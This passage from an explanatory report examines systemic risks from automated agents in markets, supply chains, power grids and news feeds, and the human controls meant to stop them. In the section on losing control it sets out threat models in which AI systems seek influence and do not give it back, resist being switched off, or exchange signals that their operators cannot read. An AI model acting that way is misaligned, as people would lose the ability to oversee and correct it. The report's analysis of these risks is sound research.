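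But a large supplier is also a more valuable target, and it may have poor security even if it can afford better. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China obtained one of the company's signing keys and used it to read email at 22 organisations, including US government departments. In 2024, a US government review board concluded that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

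Sharing a supplier can increase systemic risk even when that supplier is more reliable. Suppose 100 banks run their own computers and each is offline one day in every 100, independently of the others. On average, one bank is down each day, and a day with ten or more down practically never happens. Now suppose they all move to a cloud company that is offline one day in every 1,000. Each bank's downtime falls by 90%, so each has good reason to move. But about once every three years all 100 banks go down together, and customers cannot switch to another bank. When deciding whether to move, each bank considers its own downtime but not the harm from all the banks being offline at once.

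Sharing can also prevent conflict between agents. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent that served a whole group of users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The users had different goals but needed the same limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. The separate agents could send each other messages. The table gives results for two Claude models:

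| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for adding code to a project: share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

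In a fourth setting, where assistants arranged group meals and trips, a single agent met one user's specific request about twice as often as the teams did. The assistants sometimes finalised an order before reading a message already waiting for them. Larger teams also had a problem with the computing budget, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen.

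Better rules closed much of the gap. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book a same-day visit instead of offering an alternative, to act on information from relatives, and to finish the booking before ending the call. The teams' success rate rose to 95% with Opus 5 and 92% with Sonnet 5, higher than the single agent's. A team leader that ranked jobs by value had a similar effect on the computing budget in groups of four and eight. Separate agents can work well together if somebody designs the rules, but that is easier in one clinic than across an industry.

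The experiment tested coordination, but all the agents in a team ran on the same model, so it could not show whether a mixture of models would have done better or worse. It does show that agents with the same model can still interfere with each other. Competing firms could not simply hand their decisions to one shared agent, because an adviser that sets prices for rivals could face the same legal challenge as RealPage.

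The experiment also did not measure the main drawback of relying on one agent, which is that everyone's work stops when that agent fails. Paliskara and colleagues left out three of the computing-budget scenarios for Opus 5 because of connection errors, and excluded provider failures from part of their group-booking analysis. That was reasonable in a study of how agents cooperate, but a clinic relying on a single agent would have to deal with those failures.

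## Can a failure spread from one field to another?

False news has moved share prices within minutes, so a failure in how information travels can spread to markets. There is much less evidence that such failures go on to disrupt supply chains. In the example of the port storm, one headline led a trading program to sell shares and shoppers to buy bottled water. If failures often spread like this, feeds, markets and supply chains are one system, and a regulator who watches only one of them could miss the start of a crisis.

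False reports are a better test of this claim than real storms. A false report changes only what people and programs believe, so any fall in prices is an effect of the information. With a real storm, that effect is harder to isolate, because closing a port hurts a shipping company whether or not any software reads about it.

### The bankruptcy that had already happened

In September 2008 a six-year-old news story briefly cut the value of airlines and their suppliers by $4.2 billion, according to *Sell the rumour, buy the fact?* (Marshall, Visaltanachoti and Cooper, 2014). United Airlines' parent company had filed for bankruptcy in December 2002 and recovered by 2006. At about 1 am on Sunday 7 September, somebody opened the *Chicago Tribune*'s report of the filing on the website of a Florida newspaper, the *Sun-Sentinel*. Marshall and colleagues explain that this single visit probably put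 the story on the site's list of most-viewed business articles, because so few people were reading at that hour.

Google's software had checked that page 19 minutes earlier, and now it found a new link and followed it. The article had no dateline, but the page around it showed that day's date, so Google News indexed the story as new. The first reader arrived from Google three minutes later. Cohen (2008), a Google manager, gives this timeline in *Update on United Airlines story* and adds that the story appeared only in searches, never on Google News' headline pages.

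On Monday morning, an employee of a financial information company who was searching for recent bankruptcies found the article and sent a summary to Bloomberg's service for traders at about 10:53. The article gave United's share price as 97 cents, when the shares were trading at about $12. According to Out-Law News, the *Tribune*'s owner said that apparently nobody who passed the story on had read it.

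United's shares began to plunge at 10:57 and hit $3 at 11:00, 76% below Friday's close (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009, *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*). They were back to about $8 when Nasdaq halted trading at 11:07. United denied the story, Bloomberg corrected it, and trading resumed at 12:30 at around $11.25. But ABC7 New York reported that Nasdaq let the trades made during the fall stand, so people who had sold at $3 or $4 were left with their losses.

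The shares closed down 11.2%, although by then anyone could have known that the story was false. Carvalho and colleagues used movements in the stock market, airline shares and oil to estimate what the price would have been without the false story. United's shares returned to that estimate only on the seventh day. The economists found no support for trading difficulties or the financial crisis as explanations for the delay, although Lehman Brothers collapsed a week after the false story. Their model accounts for only about 40% of the usual variation in United's returns, so the exact day of recovery is uncertain, but the gap in the first three days was too large to attribute to noise.

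Shares in four other large American airlines also fell that morning, by between 26% and 32% at their lowest point. Carvalho and colleagues found lasting effects on these airlines' shares too, while Marshall and colleagues found that airlines in general had recovered within two hours. Both findings can be right, because the second comes from an index of many companies. Shares in three of United's suppliers fell by about 3% and recovered almost completely by the close. There is no published account of any of these suppliers losing an order.

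### The false Associated Press tweet

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), one of the world's largest news agencies. At 1:07 pm they posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. American prosecutors later charged members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported the Syrian government, over a series of attacks that included this one.

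American shares fell by about 1% in a couple of minutes and recovered about as quickly, according to *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014). According to KQED, Reuters put the brief loss for the S&P 500 companies at $136.5 billion. IBTimes UK also describes sharp moves in bonds, currencies and commodities. AP and the White House quickly denied the report, and the S&P 500 finished the day up 1%.

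The tweet came from a normally trustworthy source, so no filter made a mistake here. The University at Buffalo (2015) reports that users shared it 4,000 times in less than five minutes, and that many analysts blamed trading programs that take signals from social media. One trader told Reuters that high-frequency traders cancel their orders "on even one little tweet", according to Carrier Management (2013). Cancelled orders leave fewer buyers, which raises *k* in the feedback formula.

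The case that trading programs caused the fall rests largely on its speed. But people can also sell within two minutes, though some chose not to; Rappler mentions a senior trader who checked the claim first. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* calls it difficult to show what caused the fall, partly because firms keep their algorithms secret. A week after the fall, in *Meltdown Moments*, a statement to the futures regulator's technology committee, Chilton (2013) thought high-frequency traders had probably profited in both directions while others sold and could not buy back in time.

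### The tariff pause that came two days early

On the morning of 7 April 2025, American shares were down 2–4% because of President Trump's new tariffs. At about 8:30 a Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause in the tariffs, and Hassett replied that the president would decide. By 10:11 an account on X with about 1,100 followers was reporting that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

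Two minutes later the claim appeared on an account called Walter Bloomberg, which has more than 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, according to NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025). The television channel CNBC mentioned it at 10:14 while trying to explain why shares were rising, then displayed it on screen. Reuters published a story citing CNBC. The market rise had therefore helped to put the rumour on television, which made it look more believable. Anyone searching for confirmation would then find reports from two respected news organisations, neither of which had an independent source.

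The market gained $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18. The S&P 500 rose nearly 6% from its level just before the headline, according to The Journal, then fell back when the White House denied the report. CNBC corrected itself on air within about 20 minutes, PolitiFact found, and Reuters withdrew its story.

NBC News notes that many investors use software that scans headlines for reasons to buy or sell, but nobody has published a breakdown of who bought that morning. The origin of the rumour is also unknown. The owner of the small X account said that trading desks were already circulating the headline at 10:09, a claim NBC News could not confirm. If so, the rumour started elsewhere and then spread on X.

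On 9 April Trump did suspend many of the tariffs for 90 days. He kept a 10% tariff on most countries and raised the rate for China, and shares jumped, as *Understanding Sectoral Responses to Tariff Uncertainty via a High-Dimensional Mediation Analysis* (2026) describes. The buyers on 7 April had been right about how such news would affect prices, and their only mistake was not checking whether the news they acted on was true.

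### From share prices to empty shelves

These failures could have reached supply chains only if somebody changed an order because of the false price, and there is no record that anyone did. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2011) write in *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise?* that a week's delay is very long for a share price but most likely too short to affect companies' investment decisions.

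The reason is partly how often firms make decisions. A false price can affect an order only if it lasts until someone next looks at it. A buyer who reviews suppliers every quarter would have missed all three episodes, and one who checks closing prices each evening would have noticed only United's. In a hypothetical case, a fuel company's agent watches share prices all day and demands cash in advance from any airline whose shares fall by more than 10%. On 8 September 2008 it would have demanded cash from United at 10:58, and it would still have had a reason to do so after the market closed. An airline short of cash might then have had to cancel flights. Faster monitoring could therefore create a link that slow paperwork has so far prevented.

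News can also affect orders without first moving a share price. In May 2021 a cyberattack led Colonial Pipeline to shut a pipeline that supplies nearly half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of petrol stations ran out. Stations ran dry even in Florida, which receives most of its petrol by ship, so the shortage there came mostly from people's reaction to the shutdown. Some language models overreacted similarly to the typhoon warning in Joo and colleagues' experiment.

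When orders change, the bullwhip effect can amplify the change as it passes up the supply chain to the factory. Supply problems then affect markets in turn. When Nike revealed problems with its ordering software in 2001, its shares fell by about a fifth.

### An imagined blackout

Darius and colleagues have worked out in more detail how a cascade might spread from markets to physical supplies. They imagine an electricity grid in which AI agents sell spare power from homes with solar panels, trade it on wholesale markets and help manage the network.

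In the market part of the scenario, a favourable forecast for renewable energy makes several trading bots buy electricity. The price rises, so programs that follow trends buy too. Industry news sites report the rise, and their coverage brings in more buyers until the bubble bursts. CNBC's part in the tariff rally is a real example of news coverage bringing in buyers. The trigger is less convincing, because a forecast of more wind or sun means more supply and should normally make electricity cheaper. Electricity is also hard to speculate in, because whoever buys power for 6 pm has to use it, store it or sell it by then, which limits how long a bubble can last. Darius and colleagues argue that even a short phase of imitation could do damage, and they do not assume that the bots follow prices forever.

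In the blackout scenario, the agents that manage the grid learn to exchange compact signals that work well but mean nothing to human operators. When something unusual happens, the operators can't tell a fault from normal traffic, and a local failure spreads. The first step has some support from research. In one study that Darius and colleagues cite, agents in a smart grid learned to send 30–40% fewer messages while keeping the voltage at least as stable. That was a successful result, however, and the later steps are inferred. Nobody has simulated the whole cascade, and the diagrams that describe it are not yet precise enough to run as a model, so the scenario can't be used to estimate how likely a blackout is.

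Power grids can fail in a cascade without autonomous agents. On 28 April 2025 the voltage in Spain rose too high, generators disconnected to protect themselves, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. Almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power.

### Would language-model agents check first?

A language-model agent could have stopped the United story more easily than the other two, because the evidence was in the article itself. A program that searches for "United" and "bankruptcy" would treat the article as a reason to sell. An agent that reads the whole text in a second or two could notice the 97-cent share price and check why it was so low. Checking the tariff rumour would have taken more work, but Hassett's interview had been available for well over an hour. For the AP tweet, the only warning sign available at 1:07 was that no other news organisation had reported the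 story.

False stories can be much harder to catch than these. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026), which tests whether models can detect false financial news without outside sources, includes a report on rising share prices in which only the reason for the rise has been changed, and nothing in the altered sentence looks wrong. In an example from *VEX-Bench* (2026), one AI model had to check a false news story written by another. The story correctly says that the Federal Reserve held interest rates in March 2024, then adds that the S&P 500 fell 2.4%, when it actually rose that day. An agent that checked only the first claim would accept the false one too. AI assistants have also tended to make the most mistakes about fast-moving news, which a trading agent would most need to check.

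An agent may sell even after checking a story and finding it false. Marshall and colleagues cite an argument that selling is rational for an investor who expects others to believe the story, since the price will fall anyway. The same agent could buy near the bottom, as somebody evidently did when United's shares rose from $3 to $8 before the halt. Whether checking calms the market therefore depends on what the agent's owner has told it to maximise.

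Companies outside trading have less incentive to act on unconfirmed news. A supermarket gains nothing by joining a false panic over bottled water and loses very little by waiting ten minutes for confirmation. The danger is that its agent can act on a headline directly, whereas a human buyer might have heard the story and the correction together at the end of the day.

### How strong is each link?

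| Link | What has happened | What is only modelled or imagined | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False news to share prices | Three well-documented cases, lasting from minutes to about a week | How much of the trading was automatic | Strong |
| Price moves to news | CNBC reported the tariff rumour while explaining the rally | A lasting bubble in electricity prices | Fair: one clear case |
| Share prices to orders | No recorded case | Agents that change credit or orders when shares fall | Very weak |
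| News to orders | Panic buying of petrol in 2021 | Language models that stock up after a storm warning | Good for people, experimental for agents |
| Orders to shortages | Panic buying emptied petrol stations | Swings in orders that grow through a chain of agents | Good for people, experimental for agents |
| Supply problems to share prices | Nike in 2001 | | Strong |
| AI agents to a blackout | No recorded case | The smart-grid scenario | Untested |

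These links matter most if they form a loop, but one weak link can keep the loop harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that prices move by 80% of the size of a shock in the news, orders by 2% of the move in prices, and the news by 50% of the change in orders. The gain around the loop is 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.008, so by the feedback formula the loop adds less than 1% to the original shock.

If agents also adjust their orders directly in response to the news, by 40% of the size of the shock, orders respond by 0.016 + 0.4 = 0.416, the gain rises to 0.208, and the loop adds about 26%. Nearly all of that 26% comes from the direct link, so on these numbers, whether purchasing agents are allowed to place orders in response to a headline matters more than whether they watch share prices.

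## Could people take back control?

People could still take back most of the decisions they have handed to software in markets, supply chains and feeds, though with some difficulty. That may not last, because it gets harder as staff forget how to do the work and the alternatives close down. Dependence becomes lock-in when no one is willing to accept the expense and disruption of leaving. Lock-in is a slower failure than a crash or an outage. The software keeps running, and may even improve every year, but the people who depend on it can no longer correct or replace it.

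In the earlier example, a supermarket didn't replace its buyer when they retired, because the stock system worked well. If the system later began to order badly, somebody would have to notice, know what a good order looks like and place it by hand.

### How automation erodes the skills it relies on

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Automation therefore removes the easy parts of the job, along with the practice that prepared people for the hard parts.

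An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects too far and sets the plant swinging. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a novice, and will have to take over when something has already gone wrong. A planner who took over a supply chain during a shortage after years away from ordering could easily produce the swings seen in the beer game.

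Operators also learn how a plant behaves by running it, and classroom lessons are a poor substitute. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated systems of the time relied on supervisors who had once done the job by hand, and that their successors would lack those skills. So a company could automate successfully for years and discover that it had lost those skills only when its older staff retire.

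Monitoring an automated system is difficult. People cannot watch a screen attentively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than its staff, the staff are poorly placed to judge those decisions, a job Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with GPT-4's help scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. A hospital that looked only at those scores would have a reason to remove doctors from diagnosis, but then nobody would be in practice to take over when the model failed.

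Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Neither fully prepares them for faults that nobody has foreseen. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice. But a company under pressure to cut costs will find that training hard to justify.

### How much skill do people lose?

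The best-known recent measurement of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others, and the doctors found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it.

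The drop was probably not just chance, because the plausible range was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected number of adenomas, and more of them were men, which raises it. The researchers adjusted for both.

Workload is harder to rule out as a cause of the drop. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the centres introduced AI to 1,382 afterwards, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors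 spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas, the type that matters most for cancer, did not fall per patient.

A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share that found a growth of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after they stopped. After adjusting for differences between patients, the trial found no clear gain or loss of skill in either group, though it could have missed a moderate change.

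The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. Doctors may simply look less carefully when they are used to AI help. The experienced Norwegians also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

Neither study included the generation that worried Bainbridge. The Polish doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before joining. Sánchez treats the Polish result as an early signal that does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

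Evidence from other jobs suggests that judgement may fade faster than manual skill. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and turned off the automation. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, but many had trouble keeping track of their position, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm that stopped using its software for keeping records of clients' buildings and equipment. Its accountants no longer knew how to do the work and had to relearn it. Accounting is closer to ordering stock or managing a fund than colonoscopy is, and the case shows that an office can lose a skill and later recover it.

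### Three arguments that people could lose control

An organisation can relearn a skill if it notices the loss and has time to act. Researchers who study AI risk have made three arguments about how whole societies might lose that chance.

#### Software that pursues the wrong measure

Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, starts from the difference between what people want and what they can measure. The argument has four steps:

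1. It is easier to pursue a goal that one can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than the real goal, such as less crime.
2. Machine learning widens this gap, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever improves the measure.
3. As these systems improve, human reasoning becomes too weak by comparison to correct them.
4. Measurable goals then steer society, even where they no longer match what people want.

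Social media feeds support the first part of this argument. Facebook rewarded outrage by giving comments extra weight, and Twitter's ranking selected political tweets that users did not prefer. But people could still correct what the ranking measured, as Facebook did when it stopped counting angry-face reactions.

The researcher Carl Shulman made a similar point in the discussion below Christiano's essay. He argued that if people have AI that does roughly what they want, they will use it to build better AI and undo harms such as feeds that maximise clicks. If they have already lost the power to undo such harms, he argued, they will go on to lose nearly all control. He therefore thought a long period of partial control was unlikely. Christiano had already said there that, in the median outcome, people get AI to do what they want well enough to avoid catastrophe. The essay therefore describes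 what failure would look like without predicting that it will happen.

Whether Shulman is right depends partly on whether people recognise a bad measure while they can still change it. Spotting the problem was fairly easy when the symptom was angry posts, but it would be harder if the only people who could explain it needed the same software to understand it.

#### Production that no longer serves people

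Andrew Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) is about companies. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same outcome whoever carries out each step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off will probably rejoin the others.

Critch imagines a "production web" that forms as follows:

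1. Companies that let software make more of their decisions work faster, and the others fall behind.
2. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until they can operate without people.
3. Their software roughly maximises production, but its exact aims lie in large sets of numbers that nobody can read.
4. Cheap goods make it hard to prove that the companies do harm, and countries with loose rules grow faster than those with strict ones.
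5. When people finally object, the companies supply their basic needs and are too well defended to stop. Production then uses up the land, water and air that people need to live.

The story ends the same way whether software replaces managers or engineers first, because competition rewards automation in either order. Repairing or closing one company would not be enough, since its rivals would take its place. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make individual systems safer.

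Competition explains why companies would automate but not why they would all stop serving people, because a fully automated company that faithfully served its owners could work just as fast as one that did not. Critch must also assume that nobody can check what the software is really aiming at. Even then, owners who received no benefit from a company would have a strong reason to intervene, though they might notice too late. Critch's argument is stronger for people who own nothing, because a company can serve its shareholders well and still harm everyone else.

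Software has replaced most of the people who used to quote share prices all day, which supports the premise about speed. But no group of companies is close to running without people. The profits still go to human owners, and the trading programs depend on people to maintain the computers and supply the electricity.

#### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, do not need software with a hidden aim. Their argument could hold even if every system did what its owner asked:

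1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions depend on human work.
2. AI could do much of that work more cheaply, and organisations that refuse to use it will lose to those that do.
3. An institution that no longer needs people has less reason to serve them, and people have less power to make it.
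4. Economies, governments and cultures influence one another, so a failure in one can spread instead of being corrected by the others.
5. People could eventually lose their influence for good, and perhaps the means to stay alive.

American consumers account for about 70% of national spending, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Companies therefore need people both as customers and as workers. If wages fell close to zero, people would need another source of income to remain customers. A government could tax AI companies and share out the money, but citizens would then rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

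People might not notice the change. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people grow richer while they lose influence, and a severe one in which they cannot afford food or energy. They also say that if young people expect AI to take over a job, fewer will train for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled workers gives employers another reason to automate.

News is a small and incomplete example. AI answers send few readers to publishers, but AI companies still need someone to report recent events. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that people have delegated only a small share of choices to recommendation, trading and logistics algorithms.

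The evidence for these arguments is much better for their early premises than for their later ones:

| Premise | Markets | Supply chains | Feeds and news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software follows a measure that misses the real goal | Yes: in 2010 a fund's program followed trading volume and ignored price | Plausible: a program that minimises a firm's costs ignores patients' losses | Yes: ranking rewarded comments that users did not especially value |
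| Competition removes people from decisions | Yes for fast trading, much less for choosing investments | In part: Amazon automated ordering, but many firms keep planners | Yes for ranking |
| The system can run without people | No | No | No: it needs people to write, report and read |
| People can no longer reverse the change | No sign yet | No: Maersk and UNFI kept goods moving by hand | No: companies still change their rankings |

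### Is AI a normal technology?

The best-known reply to arguments like these is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they allow for enormous change. But they claim the change will be slow enough, and people's control over it strong enough, for ordinary institutions to cope.

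Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a new method from the products that use it and from the spread of those products. In his slides on their paper, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products. A model may pass an exam long before a hospital has found a safe use for it, retrained its staff and settled who is liable for mistakes. They want governments to prepare for a range of futures by making society more resilient, and they oppose drastic measures that would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

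British finance partly supports them, because agents have spread quickly there while firms have been slow to give them broad autonomy.

Kulveit and colleagues already assume that change will be gradual, though, so slow change does not refute their argument. A society can still lose a skill if the loss takes 30 years rather than three. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that a gradual start does not show that later effects will also be gradual. Slow change helps only if people use the time, for instance to keep their skills and build alternatives.

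*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume AI will progress without interruption while people gradually lose power. An economic slump, a war or a popular backlash could interrupt either process. Both sides are therefore forecasting how institutions will behave over decades, and current adoption figures cannot show which side is right.

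#### Do companies want systems they can control?

Companies have a commercial reason to want reliable software. In October 2023 a self-driving taxi from Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned the company, stopped funding the taxi service in 2024, while Cruise's rival Waymo kept expanding.

This incentive works well when a failure is visible and people can trace it to one company. It is weaker when ten firms' programs together cause a sell-off, or when a feed leaves readers slightly worse informed each year. A company may also have excellent control over software that harms other people, and the software's reliability then makes the harm last longer.

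For now, firms are also cautious about letting agents trade or move money. This caution gives people time, but it is not a permanent safeguard, because firms can quickly abandon it if competitors profit from doing so.

#### When organisations went back

Organisations have often reversed automation that disappointed them. Zhou's clinic stopped using an AI tool for colonoscopy after trying it for three months. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with the tool and 41.8% without it, which was no significant difference. In 2021 the property company Zillow closed its house-buying business, which had set prices partly from software estimates, after overpaying for houses and losing hundreds of millions of dollars. The payments company Klarna had said its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents, but it began hiring people again in 2025 because quality had suffered.

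These cases are good evidence that automation can be reversed, but they were easy ones, because each organisation could see the problem in its own results and could still find people able to do the work. None of them gave up a system that made money for its owner while harming others, which is the case that worries Critch and Kulveit and colleagues. Facebook's decision on angry reactions comes closer, but it did not reduce activity on the platform.

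A skill that one organisation drops may survive in another. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, then resumed the lessons in 2015, partly from fear of attacks on satellite navigation. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped. If every school had dropped the subject at the same time, the navy would have had to rebuild the skill from books. Diversity among organisations therefore protects skills as well as markets, and an industry loses that protection if everyone in it automates at once.

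### When would disruption become catastrophe?

Nearly all the failures so far were repairable. Share prices recovered after the Flash Crash, Maersk rebuilt its network and UNFI resumed normal deliveries. A catastrophe, as Kulveit and colleagues use the word, would be permanent because people could never regain their influence or would not survive.

For essential goods, the first thing that matters is whether repairs finish before supplies run out. Suppose that shops hold *S* days of food and that, when the software fails, staff can deliver a fraction *f* of the normal amount by hand. Stocks then shrink each day by 1 − *f* of a normal day's use, so they last

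*S*/(1 − *f*) days

The table shows the result for five days' stock:

| Share of deliveries staff can manage by hand | Days until stocks run out |
|---|---|
| 80% | 25 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 20% | About 6 |
| None | 5 |

Maersk said it kept about 80% of its volume moving. With deliveries at that level, five days' stock would outlast a three-week outage like UNFI's. If staff had lost enough skill to manage only half the usual deliveries, shops would run out on day ten. Halving the stock would halve the time available. The formula assumes that nobody panic-buys and that staff can move food to wherever people need it, so real shortages would start sooner in some places.

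Even empty shops in one region would not be a permanent catastrophe if other regions could send food. A temporary failure would have to meet several further conditions:

- It would have to hit food, water, power or medicine across most of the world at once, so that little help could come from outside.
- Repairs would have to take longer than supplies lasted, because skilled people, spare parts or simpler systems were gone.
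- The failure would have to obstruct its own repair, as when engineers need electricity and telephones to restore the electricity.
- The damage would have to leave people unable to rebuild, even slowly.

*What failure looks like* suggests how a single shock might meet some of these conditions. In the essay's second part, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack pushes a few automated systems into circumstances they were not trained for. Their failures cause others to fail, and some of the systems have learned to seek influence and do not give it back. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which small disruptions weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. Recent outages do not clearly show this pattern, since companies often repair weaknesses after a failure. To fit the pattern, each outage would have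 to leave society weaker, for instance because firms cut stock and staff to make up for lost sales.

For people to lose control permanently without a shock, the automated system would have to keep working after it stopped serving them and be able to prevent them from changing it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI workers. In that scenario, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the combined system would be powerful enough to stop them from taking back control.

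Today's trading programs, warehouses and data centres are a long way from running without people, who generate their power, mine their materials and repair their machines. This dependence makes a disruption worse, because the software fails if workers cannot eat or travel. But it also means that a system that stopped providing for people would soon stop working. This safeguard would disappear only if AI and robots could do all the essential physical work, including building and repairing themselves, and people had also lost the means to disable them.

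Kulveit and colleagues suggest checking whether people are losing influence by measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. The British survey of financial firms measures neither, because it counts firms rather than decisions.

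## Can automated systems be stopped in time?

People who still know how to run a market or a warehouse themselves may be too slow to step in when its software goes wrong. The most intense phase of the Flash Crash lasted about 15 seconds. Stock markets therefore have automatic controls. Some check individual orders, some cancel all of a firm's orders, and others pause trading in one share or the whole market. These controls are fairly good at containing one firm's mistake, if the firm sets them up properly. How well they work when many traders sell at once, each for a sensible reason, is much less clear. Feeds and supply chains are harder to stop because people need something to replace them.

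### Checking each order

The narrowest control is a limit that software checks before an order reaches the market. In the US, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires every broker with direct access to a stock exchange to run such checks. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the checks must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must control the checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

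The rule requiring limits was already in force when Knight Capital's program malfunctioned in 2012. Knight later paid $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the rule, according to Mondaq. Requiring limits does little good if a firm sets them badly, and a more recent case at Citigroup shows how that can happen.

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based trading company meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered a basket worth $444 billion. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, Citi's order system produced 711 alerts in a pop-up window that showed only 18 lines at a time. Of these, 65 were "hard" blocks, which the trader could not override. The rest were "soft" blocks, which the trader could dismiss without scrolling through them.

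The hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the basket, according to the FCA, and the remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The program had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader noticed and cancelled the order, about 15 minutes after entering it. Several European share indices moved sharply in the meantime.

Two teams should have caught the mistake sooner. One team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The other team was on leave, and the colleagues covering for it did not react to 284 alerts about oversized orders. Citi's London desk also had no hard limit on the total value of a basket, although its New York desk did. The two regulators fined Citi more than £61 million in total.

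Citi's limits blocked more than half of the basket, and mistakes that such limits stop completely don't become public. But such limits catch only orders that look wrong individually. In 2010 Waddell & Reed's program split its sale into small, unremarkable orders, and Rule 15c3-5 does not cover futures contracts like the ones it sold. A broker also sees only its own customers' orders. If fifty funds' agents each sell £20 million of shares after reading the same headline, every order could pass every check.

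### Switching off one firm

A kill switch is a control that immediately halts one system or one firm's activity. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires EU trading firms to have one. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. It must also know which program, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can withdraw one program's orders and leave the rest. The firm doesn't need a single button that does all this, according to ESMA (2017).

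Exchanges need a kill switch too. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to cancel a member's orders if, for example, the member's own systems can no longer do so.

Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, so it could not have removed the unwanted positions Knight had built up. It does not prevent a faulty program from sending new orders either, so firms must also be able to turn off the program.

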